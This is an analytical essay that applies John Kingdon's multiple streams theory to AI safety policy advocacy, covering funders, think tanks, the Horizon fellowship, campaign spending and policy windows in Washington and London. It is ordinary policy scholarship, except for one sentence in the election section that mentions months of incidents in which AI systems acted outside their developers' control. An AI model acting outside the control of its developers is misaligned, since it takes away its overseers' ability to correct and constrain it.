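# Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs and the AI safety policy push

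## Kingdon's theory of how issues reach the agenda

The multiple streams framework is a political science theory of how governments take up some issues and pass over others. The American political scientist John Kingdon set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which remains one of the most cited books on public policy. Kingdon argued that policy changes when someone attaches a prepared proposal to a problem during one of the brief periods when politics allows it. He called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Scholars have since applied the theory to subjects as different as smoking bans and the European Union's sugar regime. It also offers a way to judge the achievements of AI safety groups, the organisations whose policy work centres on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

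### The question and the evidence

Kingdon wanted to know why people in and around government pay attention to some subjects and not others at a given time. He distinguishes the agenda, which is the list of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to, from the alternatives, which are the possible responses they seriously consider once a subject is on the list. Presidents, senior appointees, prominent members of Congress, parties and the press do most to set the agenda. Academics, career officials, congressional staff and other specialists, most of them unknown to the public, do most to determine the alternatives. A group with little influence over the agenda may therefore still have considerable influence over how Washington responds to the subjects on it.

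Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy in four yearly rounds from 1976 to 1979, and also assembled 23 case studies. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, puts the number of participants at more than 240. The yearly rounds let Kingdon follow subjects as they rose and faded, before anyone knew which would lead to legislation.

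Kingdon took the basic structure of his theory from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe how universities and similar bodies make decisions. In these "organised anarchies", members bring their worries, grievances and favourite remedies to whatever meeting is being held, rather than agreeing on a goal and then searching for the best way to reach it. The outcome depends on which of these happen to be present that day. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) explains what Kingdon borrowed by quoting the model's phrase "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Many people in politics start with a solution and spend years looking for a problem that will make others want it.

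Kingdon also adopted the model's picture of decision-makers. They have little time, join and leave the process at different stages, understand only part of how their own institution works, and often do not know what policy they prefer until late in the process. Above all, they face ambiguity, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, distinguish from uncertainty. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity, because people can think about the same facts in several ways. COVID-19, for example, was a matter of public health, but also of civil rights, the economy and globalisation. A minister who has not decided what kind of problem an issue is remains open to persuasion by a policy entrepreneur.

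### Three streams

Kingdon pictured three streams of activity running through government, each mostly at its own pace and with its own people.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that people come to see as problems needing government action. People can put up with a bad condition for decades, and it becomes a problem only when enough of them think government should do something about it. Officials learn of conditions through indicators such as the crime rate or the level of emissions, through feedback on existing programmes, and through focusing events, which are crises, disasters or striking incidents that draw attention to a problem. Kingdon did not define focusing events precisely. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues use the political scientist Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, which requires that the event be sudden and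 fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. They caution that nobody can tell beforehand whether such an event will move the agenda.

In the policy stream, specialists draft, circulate and revise proposals, often before any demand for them exists. Kingdon compared this to the primeval soup in which life began, with ideas colliding and recombining, and most of them dying out. Meanwhile, advocates use papers, hearings, speeches and bills with no chance of passing to accustom officials and other specialists to a proposal, a process called softening up. Cairney reads Kingdon's evolutionary comparison as implying that this may take decades. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, affordable and consistent with the values of specialists in the field, and if politicians and the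 public seem likely to accept it.

The politics stream consists of public mood, elections, changes of government and the balance of organised interests. "Mood" here means the public mood as officials perceive it, which may differ from poll results. Specialists in the policy stream try to persuade one another with evidence and argument, whereas politicians reach agreement by bargaining, and join coalitions to gain something or for fear of being left out.

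### Windows and coupling

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can be attached to a problem and acted on. Windows open in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens or a crisis strikes, or in the politics stream, when the government or the national mood changes. Herweg and colleagues point out that windows do not open in the policy stream, because a good new idea does not create an opportunity by itself. Some windows are predictable, since budgets are set every year and laws come up for renewal, and Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canada in which elections were the most frequent source of windows.

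In its summary of Kingdon, Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists several reasons why policy windows close. People may believe they have dealt with the problem, or conclude that nothing will happen. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. A window may also close because no single alternative emerges, which is why Kingdon stressed preparation. Once a window is open, he wrote, it is "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

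Coupling means joining a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment. When all three are present, a subject is much more likely to move from the general agenda to the shorter list of matters officials are about to decide. If any one is missing, the subject usually drops off the agenda.

One of Kingdon's own cases, the health maintenance organisation, shows how the parts of his theory fit together. By 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes Congress had created five years earlier, was climbing fast, and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative to counter Democratic plans for national insurance. Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minneapolis, had a proposal ready. Patients would pay a fixed sum in advance to an organisation that provided all their care, so the organisation would gain from keeping them well rather than from treating them more. Prepaid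 group practices, notably the Kaiser plans in California, had worked this way for decades. Ellwood gave the idea a new name and a new argument, about costs and incentives, that could appeal to a Republican administration, and took it to senior officials in the health department. Nixon endorsed it in 1971, and Congress passed a Health Maintenance Organization Act in 1973. Neither the rising costs nor the administration's search for a proposal pointed to this particular remedy.

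Advocates can also attach the same solution to one problem after another. Kingdon found that supporters of urban mass transit promoted much the same buses and trains first to relieve traffic congestion, then to reduce air pollution when the environmental movement grew, and then to save fuel after the oil shortages of the 1970s. Success in one field may also open a window in the next. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, reformers used the same arguments and some of the same allies to push for deregulating trucking.

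### Who counts as a policy entrepreneur

Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may work inside or outside government, in elected or appointed posts, interest groups or research organisations. Their distinguishing trait is that they invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". Mintrom, in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, takes the passage describing this trait as the standard definition. The return need not be financial. Kingdon thought some wanted a job or a larger budget, some wanted to see their values in law, and some just enjoyed taking part in policymaking.

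Successful policy entrepreneurs shared three qualities. They had a claim to be heard, based on expertise, an ability to speak for others or a post with formal power. They had political connections or negotiating skill. They were also persistent, which Kingdon regarded as perhaps the most important quality, because much of the work consists of repeating the same talks and lunches until a window opens. In Kingdon's words, advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Mintrom, in a later survey of the research, adds social acuity and the ability to build a team, and accepts that an organisation may count as an entrepreneur if it consistently trains staff who promote new policy. This broader definition is useful when the advocate is a think tank or a network and no individual stands out as Ellwood did.

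A policy entrepreneur is committed to a proposal and may have no client, whereas a lobbyist's occupation is to represent a client or a membership on whatever matters to them. Much of a lobbyist's job is to stop things from happening. One person can be both a lobbyist and a policy entrepreneur.

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, argue that Kingdon never made clear who acts in each stream, and they use terms from other parts of political science to identify these groups. An epistemic community is a set of scientists, officials and other experts who share an understanding of a problem, such as the researchers who established how climate change works. An instrument constituency is a group that forms around a policy tool. Supporters of emissions trading, for example, may disagree about why they want it but still cooperate for years to refine the design and press governments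 to adopt it. Mukherjee and Howlett assign the politics stream to advocacy coalitions, which are alliances that share beliefs and compete with rival alliances to get their choices adopted. An entrepreneur may belong to any of these groups, but also connects one stream with another, which membership alone does not involve. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård distinguishes entrepreneurs from "problem brokers", who persuade policymakers that a condition is a problem without pressing any particular remedy.

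People outside political science often confuse the policy window with the Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable, so politicians can support them without ruining their careers. That range may stay the same for years, while a policy window is an opportunity to push a proposal and may last a few weeks. A proposal can be respectable for a decade without a policy window opening for it. Softening up is the closest concept in Kingdon's theory to shifting the Overton window, but its audience is mainly specialists and officials.

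### Criticisms and replies

The oldest criticism is that the streams are not independent, because the same people are often active in all three. Cairney cites a study of schools policy in Texas in which the key actors took part in every stream, and *Interest groups in multiple streams* finds that interest groups worked across the streams in German labour market policy and in the EU's regulation of chemicals. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, and that the streams need only behave as if they were independent. This is a fair defence of the theory as a way to organise a case, but it works less well if the theory is meant to explain the outcome. When one organisation publicises the problem, drafts the remedy and has friends in office, saying that it "coupled" the streams may mean only that it got the policy it wanted.

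A second complaint, made by Cairney, is that most scholars apply the theory superficially, repeating the metaphor of streams and windows without defining the terms or tying them to their results. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles in English-language peer-reviewed journals that cited Kingdon or the main later statements of the theory between 2014 and 2022. Only 334, fewer than one in ten, said in their abstracts that they applied it. Health, governance and the environment made up about two thirds of those, and technology policy was one of many subjects that shared the last fifth.

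The choice of cases is also a problem. A scholar who works backwards from a law that passed will nearly always find someone who pushed for it, a problem it addressed, and an election or scandal around the same time. People who pushed just as hard for something that failed leave fewer traces and attract fewer studies. Petridou and colleagues note a related problem, that researchers often use the entrepreneur to explain whatever institutions and circumstances cannot. Kingdon was less exposed to this than many successors. The book includes subjects that went nowhere, such as national health insurance under President Carter, when the 1976 election seemed to open a window but no plan passed. Kingdon also gave individuals a modest role, comparing entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for the big wave, who could ride it if they were ready but could not create it.

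Kingdon's theory also reflects the country he studied, the United States, which has two main parties, a separately elected president and Congress, and a huge number of competing specialists. Cairney's review suggests that entrepreneurs in smaller settings can do more than wait for an opportunity and use it, and gives the example of a mayor of London who both framed the case for a road congestion charge and was the audience for it. Governments also copy from abroad, so specialists elsewhere may have already softened up a proposal before it arrives. Advocates who make no headway in one institution may also take the matter to a friendlier one. This tactic is common in the EU, where how people define a problem helps decide which body handles it.

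### Making the theory testable

According to *The Multiple Streams Framework*, a panel announcement from the International Public Policy Association, scholars began to replace passing references to the framework with systematic use in the mid-2010s. Much of this work rests on a single hypothesis, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, set out to make usable in case studies. It holds that the agenda is more likely to change if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. The three authors consider the streams ready when policymakers see a problem that deserves attention, a viable proposal exists, and at least one person in an elected leadership position, such as the responsible minister, actively supports it. Researchers can check each of these conditions separately.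 Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, a single case cannot prove or disprove it.

The other major revision extends the theory from agenda setting to the decision itself. Kingdon stopped at the point where a subject was up for decision, which leaves out most of what lobbyists and legislators fight about. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a guide for policymakers based on this literature, defines success as a government choosing an idea over its rivals and formally adopting it. Herweg and colleagues add a second round of coupling to cover this stage. Once a subject is up for decision, a politician they call a political entrepreneur, typically a minister, has to assemble a majority for it through concessions, package deals and some manipulation. The outside advocate who got it that far may by then have little control over the text.

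Scholars who apply the theory to parliamentary systems place parties in two streams. Party experts work among the specialists in the policy stream and carry proposals into the party, while party leaders decide in the politics stream what the party will adopt. The theory needs more adjustment for the EU, which has no single government to change and where several institutions must agree. Petridou and colleagues cite work finding that policy change there requires a coherent coalition of entrepreneurs rather than a single one.

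### What a claim of entrepreneurship must show

Together, the definition and the hypothesis set a standard for any claim that a person or group acted as a policy entrepreneur and succeeded.

An advocate can take credit for a particular rule only if the proposal for it existed before the policy window opened. Dated papers, draft bills and testimony can establish this, but what they propose must closely match the rule. Cairney warns that governments often seize on a vague idea during a window and leave the details for later, so having long called for "regulation" is not enough.

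The advocates must also have had access to the people who decided, which corresponds to Kingdon's "claim to a hearing." Evidence of this access includes meetings, invitations to testify, requests for drafting help, and former colleagues in office. A well-funded campaign whose material no official read would not meet this requirement.

Finally, the result would probably have been different without the entrepreneur. This is by far the hardest to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is indirect: what officials were already planning, whether other groups were offering the same thing, and what governments did at the same time in places where nobody was pushing for it. Ellwood easily passes the first two tests, but this one is less certain. Prepaid practices were already well known, and an administration worried about costs might have turned to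 them without him. It would probably have taken longer, though, and the plan might well have looked different.

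## Who acts as a policy entrepreneur for AI safety, and with what resources

Paul Ellwood, the physician behind the health maintenance organisation, wrote his own proposal and took it to officials himself. In AI safety, different organisations divide the work. One foundation has supplied most of the money, think tanks write proposals, fellowship programmes put trained people into government offices, and campaign groups lobby legislators and spend money on elections. Kingdon's definition of a policy entrepreneur fits some of them much better than others.

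### The funder

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was funding technology policy work in Washington years before ChatGPT. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The funder has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The table lists some of its main grants to organisations that work on AI policy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the source for all but the last, which comes from a grants database, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

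| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Starting the think tank |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
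| May 2023 | RAND Corporation | $10 million | Biosecurity research |
| 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General support |

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's AI commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone. These totals cover technical research, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do technical research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. Policy work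 probably receives a much smaller share.

Other donors are catching up with Coefficient Giving. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors, estimates that Longview Philanthropy will direct about $350 million in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total would then fall from roughly three quarters in 2025 to a little over half. These figures are rough and may count some money twice.

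Kingdon lists money among an entrepreneur's resources, so a foundation like Open Philanthropy can qualify. It is less clear that Open Philanthropy has advocated anything in particular. A spokesman told Politico that many of its grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks", and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both of the 2023 grants at his own discretion. A funder that chooses the subject and leaves the conclusions to others is investing in the policy stream as a whole, so it should not be credited with every proposal that results. But Kingdon's definition also covers advocates for "the prominence of ideas", and Open Philanthropy fits that wording well, since it spent years paying specialists to take catastrophic risk seriously.

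Coefficient Giving has also moved closer to direct advocacy. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to oversee its US AI policy work and government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

### The think tank

Think tanks fit the definition more easily, because they write proposals and try to persuade officials to adopt them. Their papers and testimony are dated, so the timing of a proposal is easy to check.

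The older institutions usually decline to advocate as institutions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank with several Open Philanthropy grants, told Politico that it takes no institutional positions, though its researcher Paul Scharre has argued for licensing advanced AI. When Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing proposal among congressional staff in April 2023, he stressed that it was "not a RAND report". In such cases the researcher acts as the entrepreneur and gets a hearing because of the institution's reputation, which a newcomer with the same paper would lack.

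The smaller groups that appeared in 2023 have a narrower purpose and fit the definition as organisations. Matsakis described three of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published research on reducing risks from the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which co-founder Eric Gastfriend was funding himself, planned to become a major player in AI policy. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute published opinion polls and said it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of launching. Unlike policy papers, polls inform politicians about the public mood, which belongs to the politics stream.

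The nearest equivalent in London is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology. It was publishing recommendations in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so at least some of its proposals predate the surge of interest in AI. Politico said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave little supporting detail.

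The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, has adopted Kingdon's vocabulary for its AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship. Participants develop detailed proposals on questions such as how the government should evaluate advanced models before using them. About 3,700 people applied for the 2026 intake, according to the federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). GovAI, a research centre that began at Oxford, also runs a summer fellowship in Washington, where participants spend about three months on a supervised research project, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Both programmes add to the stock of proposals without placing fellows on a legislator's staff. The Horizon fellowship is more contentious because it does place them there.

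### The fellow in a government office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a problem its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had while recruiting for CSET in 2019. He found that people who knew the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Open Philanthropy housed the project for its first round because he had no legal entity of his own, and that he ran it independently throughout.

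Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces, sets out how the programme works:

1. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They need knowledge of a technology such as AI or biotechnology, but no policy experience.
2. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and remotely. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field.
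3. In April and May they approach the offices and think tanks they would like to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers.
4. From about the summer they work full-time for the host, which supervises and directs them. Junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks, stay for six months and the others for a year, with the possibility of a second term.

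Horizon pays its fellows throughout their placements, so the host gains a specialist without having to find the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress or the federal government. Base pay for the 2027 group is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000.

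Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in government or policy, including at the State Department and the Department of War. If that figure is right, the programme's lasting effect comes more from who holds these jobs five or ten years later than from what a fellow does during one year.

Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows. Tax filings show that 11 funders granted it $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest grant, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In a count made after August 2025, Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.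 Other fellows went to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks that include the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Fifteen congressional placements over several years is a small number for an institution with 535 voting members. TechCongress, an older programme with a broader technology remit, placed 15 people in 2026 alone, according to its *Where They're Serving*. But some of Horizon's placements were in unusually important offices. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him develop AI legislation, and Politico found a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity in each of their offices. Expertise is also scarce in Congress. Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office* (2026) reported that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to have a personal staffer working only on AI. A fellow may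 therefore be the only person in an office with time to read a technical proposal closely.

A Horizon fellow is not necessarily a policy entrepreneur, because fellows work on whatever the office wants rather than choosing a proposal and pushing it. A spokesman for Senator Martin Heinrich said that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not select for belief in long-term AI risks. Some of its fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

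Some evidence links the Horizon fellowship to causes that effective altruists favour. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's profile of one fellow, placed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, credits her with "supporting export controls", which many effective altruists favour. The Washington Examiner notes that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. National security conservatives had their own reasons to want such a bill, so the placement alone is very weak evidence of the fellowship's influence.

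Most fellows are closer to Kingdon's specialist staff, who help determine the alternatives, than to entrepreneurs. They can tell a legislator which proposals are workable and which outside experts are worth calling. A fellow who arrived with a proposal and persuaded the office to adopt it would be an entrepreneur, but that has to be shown case by case. Horizon only half meets Mintrom's test for organisations, since it consistently trains staff but denies that it trains them to promote any policy. It clearly provides access, which people with many different aims could use.

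The Talos Fellowship, Horizon's smaller counterpart in Brussels, prepares people for careers in European AI policy. It has combined an eight-week online course, a summit in Brussels and paid placements of four to six months, mostly at think tanks. Its fellows therefore tend to start out working less closely with the officials who draft laws than Horizon's fellows in Congress do.

### An experiment with state legislators

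Most evidence about outreach to officials comes from the people who do it, who have a motive to believe it works. To test it, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, sending each office one of six messages at random. Some offices got a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest got only a description of the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

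In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff report that stories raised legislators' engagement by 34 percent over the basic description and expert information raised it by 28 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and legislators of both parties responded to both. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI legislation.

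The paper describes these emails as "policy entrepreneur outreach" and is one of the few experimental studies to apply the term to AI. Its results support the modest claim that a cheap message from a little-known group can win some attention on a technical subject. The experiment measured clicks on links and registration or attendance at a webinar, not votes or laws. None of the messages was mainly about catastrophic risk, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when far fewer groups were competing for legislators' attention.

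### From lobbying to elections

Campaign groups are the clearest case of entrepreneurship because they openly ask officials for the policies they want, with no outside client. In London, ControlAI briefs members of Parliament and asks them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had done so by December 2025. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and registered its first US federal lobbyist in 2023.

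Kingdon valued persistence in policy entrepreneurs, but an organisation's persistence depends on donors. The Center for AI Policy wrote a model bill that would have required licences for advanced AI and, by its own count, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It closed in 2025 when its money ran out.

American tax law helps explain why so much of the early money went to research and training. Charities, which can offer donors a tax deduction, may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. Election spending must go through other bodies, such as super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

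In the 2026 election cycle, safety advocates began using those bodies on a large scale. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Another group, Public First Action, received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic in February and a promise of $20 million more in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026).

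The total depends on which groups count as AI safety groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs on the safety side had spent $44.4 million as of 6 November, compared with $27.9 million on the industry side, but it classes Guardrails Alliance as populist rather than part of the AI safety faction. Anthropic's money is even harder to classify because the company sells the technology it wants governments to regulate. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) lists Anthropic among donors that together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups.

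This spending acts on the politics stream. Grants to CSET or Horizon affected which proposals existed and who in an office could explain them, but they could do little about a legislator who understood a bill and was afraid to vote for it. Election money can help replace that legislator or reassure others that they can support regulation without losing their seats. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's EA community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared a rich industry group would frighten politicians into silence. Public First Action also set out to build a coalition in this stream when it started a $15 million project in July 2026 to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

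Election donors fit Kingdon's definition less closely than lobbying groups do. Those who spoke to Curi said that neither party nor specific policy positions were their main motive. They were donating to keep regulation politically possible, and someone else would have to propose the legislation.

The November results may overstate the influence of AI safety groups. All 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, opposed lost, according to Gage, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But many of these candidates might have lost anyway, because Democrats won the midterms and 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Before the vote, Hashim and Irwin (2026) argued in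 *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the industry's main super PAC was struggling mainly because voters wanted regulation, after months of incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control. If they are right, safety donors had prepared for a change in public opinion that they did not create.

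## The policy windows after ChatGPT in Washington, London and Brussels

AI was on the US federal agenda well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but mainly as a source of economic growth and military advantage. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023) uses Kingdon's streams to analyse 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Nearly all the focusing events and indicators in them were economic or geopolitical. The documents often endorsed ethics in general terms but seldom proposed specific measures. Schiff suggests that privacy did better than most ethical concerns because it seemed to have technical fixes, while proposals to reduce inequality conflicted with what American officials would accept. He thought the window was still open for entrepreneurs who could turn ethical concerns into concrete policies. But official documents cannot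 show what outsiders were drafting, and the ethical concerns he discusses are mostly privacy, transparency and fairness rather than catastrophe.

The peer-reviewed work that applies Kingdon to the years after ChatGPT is mostly about companies. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped large technology firms gain power. In a follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they argue that these firms act across several streams and stages of policymaking at once. Neither study is about AI safety groups, so anyone judging those groups has to work from the dates of their proposals, evidence of their access and an estimate of what governments would have done without them.

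### Washington: licences and reporting duties

In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing plan intended to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. In an email that Politico obtained for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later said this was because it was unfinished. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

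In the same month Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to hold a licence to develop advanced AI. Alstott's plan came five months earlier, when ChatGPT had already opened the policy window. His access is well documented, but it is much harder to show that he changed the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly recommended licensing in May, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the senators could have taken the idea from him. Blumenthal's office also had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the framework. Alstott kept his text private, so outsiders could not easily compare it with the framework.

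Congress did not enact licensing, but President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed reporting duties. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale no publicly known model had then reached, had to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and a major executive action the White House was about to take. He had overseen technology and national security policy in the same White House, which gave him good access. But he also had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying background to drafting a clause.

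Reporting succeeded where licensing failed largely because it needed fewer people to agree. A general licensing system would have required majorities in both chambers to pass a new law. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the administration read as letting the president demand information from industry. Reporting was also a lighter burden on companies, which had to disclose their work but did not need permission for it. The leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, so the administration was already moving in this direction, which weakens RAND's claim to have made the difference.

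Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, which had passed nothing to replace this one.

### London: an entrepreneur inside the government

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. By May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was talking about AI differently. The official summary of his meeting with the heads of AI companies, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards "God-like AI".

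According to Hogarth, the department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI when he arrived. Within 18 weeks the taskforce had assembled a team to test advanced models, recruited a senior policy specialist from OpenAI and begun arranging access to the companies' systems. On 26 October Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reports that Hogarth stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the institute.

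The following week Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight governments, including China's, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The Institute for Government also lists an agreement on government testing of AI models and an international advisory panel modelled on the one for climate change. The participants disagreed about what problem they were trying to solve. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, describes three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some feared human extinction, while others, notably Meta's representatives, thought the dangers were modest. Martin's own camp saw a set of separate security problems that governments could manage. Testing may have been easy to agree on because people in all three camps could support it for their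 own reasons.

Part of the idea was several years old. In 2021 the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do. Their proposal closely matches the institute's main job, although it did not specify a new institute or a summit. Several more detailed suggestions came too late to explain the decision to act. In July 2023, for example, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the taskforce concentrate on evaluating advanced models, but by then the taskforce already existed.

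The summit owed a good deal to Sunak himself. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, suggests that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, may have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy, which would explain why he called a global summit before settling Britain's own position. Gill also thinks Sunak sincerely believed the issue mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Ministers attributed much of their change of direction to the technology itself, calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

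Hogarth is a hard case for Kingdon's theory because ministers chose him after he had made his views public, so they may already have wanted much of what he offered. Policy entrepreneurs can work inside government, and as chair he had access. The best evidence of his influence would come from learning who recommended him and what remit, if any, officials had drafted before they approached him. It is safer to credit him with the kind of body Britain got, one that employs technical researchers to test models, than with the government's decision to act.

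The institute survived the change of government in 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security, but it still tests leading models. The Labour government had also promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports said the government's bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and put the AI Security Institute at arm's length from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced the bill.

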